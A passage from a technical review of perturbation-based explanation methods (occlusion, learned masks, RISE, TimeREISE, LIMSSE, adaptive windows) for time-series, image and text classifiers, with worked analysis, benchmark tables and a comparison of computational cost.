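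On hospital records, where a GRU predicts whether a patient will die from 48 hourly measurements, he replaced the 20% of inputs ranked most important with zeros and measured the remaining accuracy, where lower is better. It was 0.943 with his method, 0.971 with occlusion and 0.975 with Dynamask. A version of his mask that used zeros instead of a learned replacement reached 0.951, so three quarters of the improvement over Dynamask was achieved without the learned replacement. He suggests that zeros, which are the dataset average after normalisation, are more informative here than each patient's own average because many measurements barely change during a stay.

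A mask also doesn't show the sign of an effect. Enguehard acknowledges that his method can't distinguish inputs that support a prediction from inputs that count against it. An occlusion map distinguishes them by whether the score drops or rises when an input is hidden.

### Averaging over random masks

RISE uses random masks that hide many parts of the input at once, and rates each pixel by the average score over the masks that leave it visible. According to Covert and colleagues, it makes each mask by drawing a coarse grid of visible and hidden cells, enlarging the grid to the size of the image and shifting it by a random amount.

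Random masking can detect redundant cues that lie far apart, because some masks hide all the other copies. Suppose any one of three distant cues gives a score of 1, and each cell stays visible with probability $p$. When a given cue is visible, the score is always 1. When an irrelevant step is visible, the score is 1 unless all three cues are hidden, so it averages $1-(1-p)^3$. The cue's saliency therefore exceeds that of an irrelevant step by $(1-p)^3$. If the classifier needs all three cues, the difference is $p^2(1-p)$.

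| Share of the input visible | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three cues is enough | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| All three cues are necessary | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

A narrow sliding window gives exactly zero saliency in the first case. Random masks find the cues, but only if they hide enough of the input, and masks that hide a lot work badly when the classifier needs all the evidence together. The right share of the input to leave visible therefore depends on how the classifier combines its evidence.

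The size of the cells matters in the same way as a window width. For an additive classifier with contributions $a_i$, sharp-edged cells of length $g$ and a random shift, two steps at distance $d$ share a cell with probability $\max(0, 1-d/g)$. The importance of step $t$ works out as

$$\text{constant} + (1-p)\sum_i a_i \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{|t-i|}{g}\right).$$

This map matches the one a sliding window of width $g$ produces, apart from the constant and the factor. Random masks solve the problem of distant redundant cues, but they spread importance across neighboring positions exactly as much as occlusion does.

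*TimeREISE* (Mercier, Dengel and Ahmed, 2022) adapts the method to time series. It masks each channel separately and combines masks of several densities and cell sizes, so the user chooses a set of each instead of a single value. With cells of 5, 20 and 80 steps in equal numbers, a single important step would give 17 steps a saliency of at least half the peak, and faint saliency would extend 79 steps to each side.

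The method was tested on 17 datasets with the InceptionTime network, using 100 test series from each dataset. The scores below are the average accuracy as the highest-ranked values are removed (deletion, lower is better) or added to a series of mean values (insertion, higher is better). The table gives the averages and the results for one dataset with medium-length series and the three with the longest series.

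| Dataset | Steps | Deletion: TimeREISE / occlusion | Insertion: TimeREISE / occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 17, average | 24 to 4,201 | 0.25 / 0.33 | 0.75 / 0.67 |
| FordA | 500 | 0.39 / 0.48 | 0.94 / 0.85 |
| AsphaltPavementType | 1,543 | 0.414 / 0.417 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
| HandOutlines | 2,709 | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.39 |
| AsphaltRegularity | 4,201 | 0.593 / 0.590 | 0.98 / 0.99 |

TimeREISE performs clearly better on average, but its advantage disappears on the three datasets with the longest series, possibly because the same number of masks has to cover many more steps. Mercier and colleagues don't state the width of their occlusion window, so a badly chosen width could also explain part of the average advantage.

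Mercier and colleagues tested occlusion and TimeREISE on a dataset with known anomalies, each a single sharp peak. Both methods also marked the points next to the peak. Mercier and colleagues defend this by arguing that changing the neighbours influences the peak. That may be true of the network, but both methods would mark the neighbours even if the network ignored them.

### Keeping short pieces of text

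LIMSSE, a method for text by Poerner and colleagues, draws 3,000 short substrings of the document, each one to six words long. It runs the classifier on each substring alone, rather than on the document with that substring hidden. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which words the substring contains, and uses each word's weight as its importance.

The classifier scores each substring without the rest of the document, so one copy of a cue can't hide the importance of another. If either of two distant words is enough for the decision, both get full credit. The linear model also limits the smearing of importance onto neighbouring words. A neighbour of an important word appears in some substrings without that word, and the low scores of those substrings reduce the neighbour's weight.

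If the classifier needs two words more than five positions apart, no substring contains both, so this method gives neither word any credit, whereas occlusion would show a full drop for each. The maximum substring length is therefore also a width setting, but the results are less sensitive to it because the sample includes every shorter length.

Poerner and colleagues report that LIMSSE did best on their mixed documents, where occlusion's results changed erratically with the window width, but that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation were more consistent across all their tasks. LIMSSE may also need more samples for longer texts. A sample of 3,000 substrings averaging 3.5 words includes each word of a 200-word document about 52 times, but each word of a 2,000-word document only about five times.

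### Windows fitted to the input

A more direct solution is to vary the length of the sliding window. SSET, a method for time series classifiers, does this by searching over subsequence lengths. Segment methods instead cut the signal at natural boundaries. For video, a mask can follow a moving object by using optical flow, an estimate of how each pixel moves between frames.

A simple rule for such a search is to take the shortest window that achieves, say, 90% of the largest drop found at any width. On the toy classifier, this rule correctly returns steps 8 to 13. It returns the same steps if the six steps contribute equally and independently. In that case, the sweep with random windows also selected width 6, but its averaged map marked eight steps. The rule avoids this error because it reports the window itself instead of an average over overlapping windows. When the evidence is at steps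 3–5 and 16–18, however, it returns steps 3 to 18, including the ten steps in between that contain no evidence.

Fong and Vedaldi tried a rule of this kind on about 20,000 photographs. They blurred circles of various sizes, kept the 10% of circles that lowered the score most, and chose the centre of the smallest one kept. This point counted as a hit if it lay on the right object.

| Method | Hits |
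|---|---|
| Centre of the image | 27.9% |
| Learned mask | 37.5% |
| Smallest effective circle | 42.3% |
| Standard occlusion | 44.5% |
| Soft blurred circles of one size | 45.4% |

Letting the size vary did slightly worse than fixing it, and the learned mask did worst of the four explanation methods. This test requires only one point, and a method that looks for the smallest decisive part can reasonably choose something beside the object. When the task was to draw a box around the object, which depends on extent, the learned mask had an error of 43 to 44% and occlusion 49 to 51%. For that test, Fong and Vedaldi set the penalty on the hidden area to ten times their usual value, so they too adjusted it to the task.

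The window in two other methods, WinIT and WinTSR, covers the delay between an input and the later predictions it affects. This is useful for a network that makes a new prediction at every step, but it doesn't determine how many neighbouring inputs to hide together.

### Classifier runs and gradients

The methods differ widely in what they require of the classifier. The table gives the number of classifier runs per input at the settings used in the papers. The counts for sliding windows are for a heartbeat of 216 steps.

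| Method | Runs | Gradients needed | What limits the marked size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion at width 25 | 240 | no | the width |
| Occlusion at seven widths | 1,632 | no | the widths tried |
| Every full-size window of every length | 23,436 | no | one unbroken block |
| Learned mask for an LSTM | 500, each with a backward pass | yes | the two penalty weights |
| Image masks at six areas | 9,600, each with a backward pass | yes | the area and the smoothing kernel |
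| TimeREISE | masks × densities × cell sizes | no | the cell sizes |
| LIMSSE | 3,000 | no | the longest substring |

A backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the LSTM mask takes roughly as much as 1,500 forward passes, close to an occlusion sweep over seven widths. Tuning the penalty weights multiplies this computation, as trying more widths does for occlusion. Enguehard dropped the area constraint because finding the right area means training several masks for every input.

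In practice, learning a mask requires the model's gradient as well as its inputs and outputs, although Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby write that it requires access only to the inputs and outputs. A remote server normally doesn't return the gradient. A user could estimate it by changing one step of the input at a time, but for 216 steps and 500 iterations that would take 108,500 runs of the model.

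Sarpong and Commey recommend RISE's approach for classifiers that the user can't look inside, since it needs no gradients and all its runs can proceed in parallel. Sliding windows and LIMSSE share both advantages. The iterations of a learned mask must run one after another, because each starts from the result of the last, although a user can optimise masks for several inputs at once.
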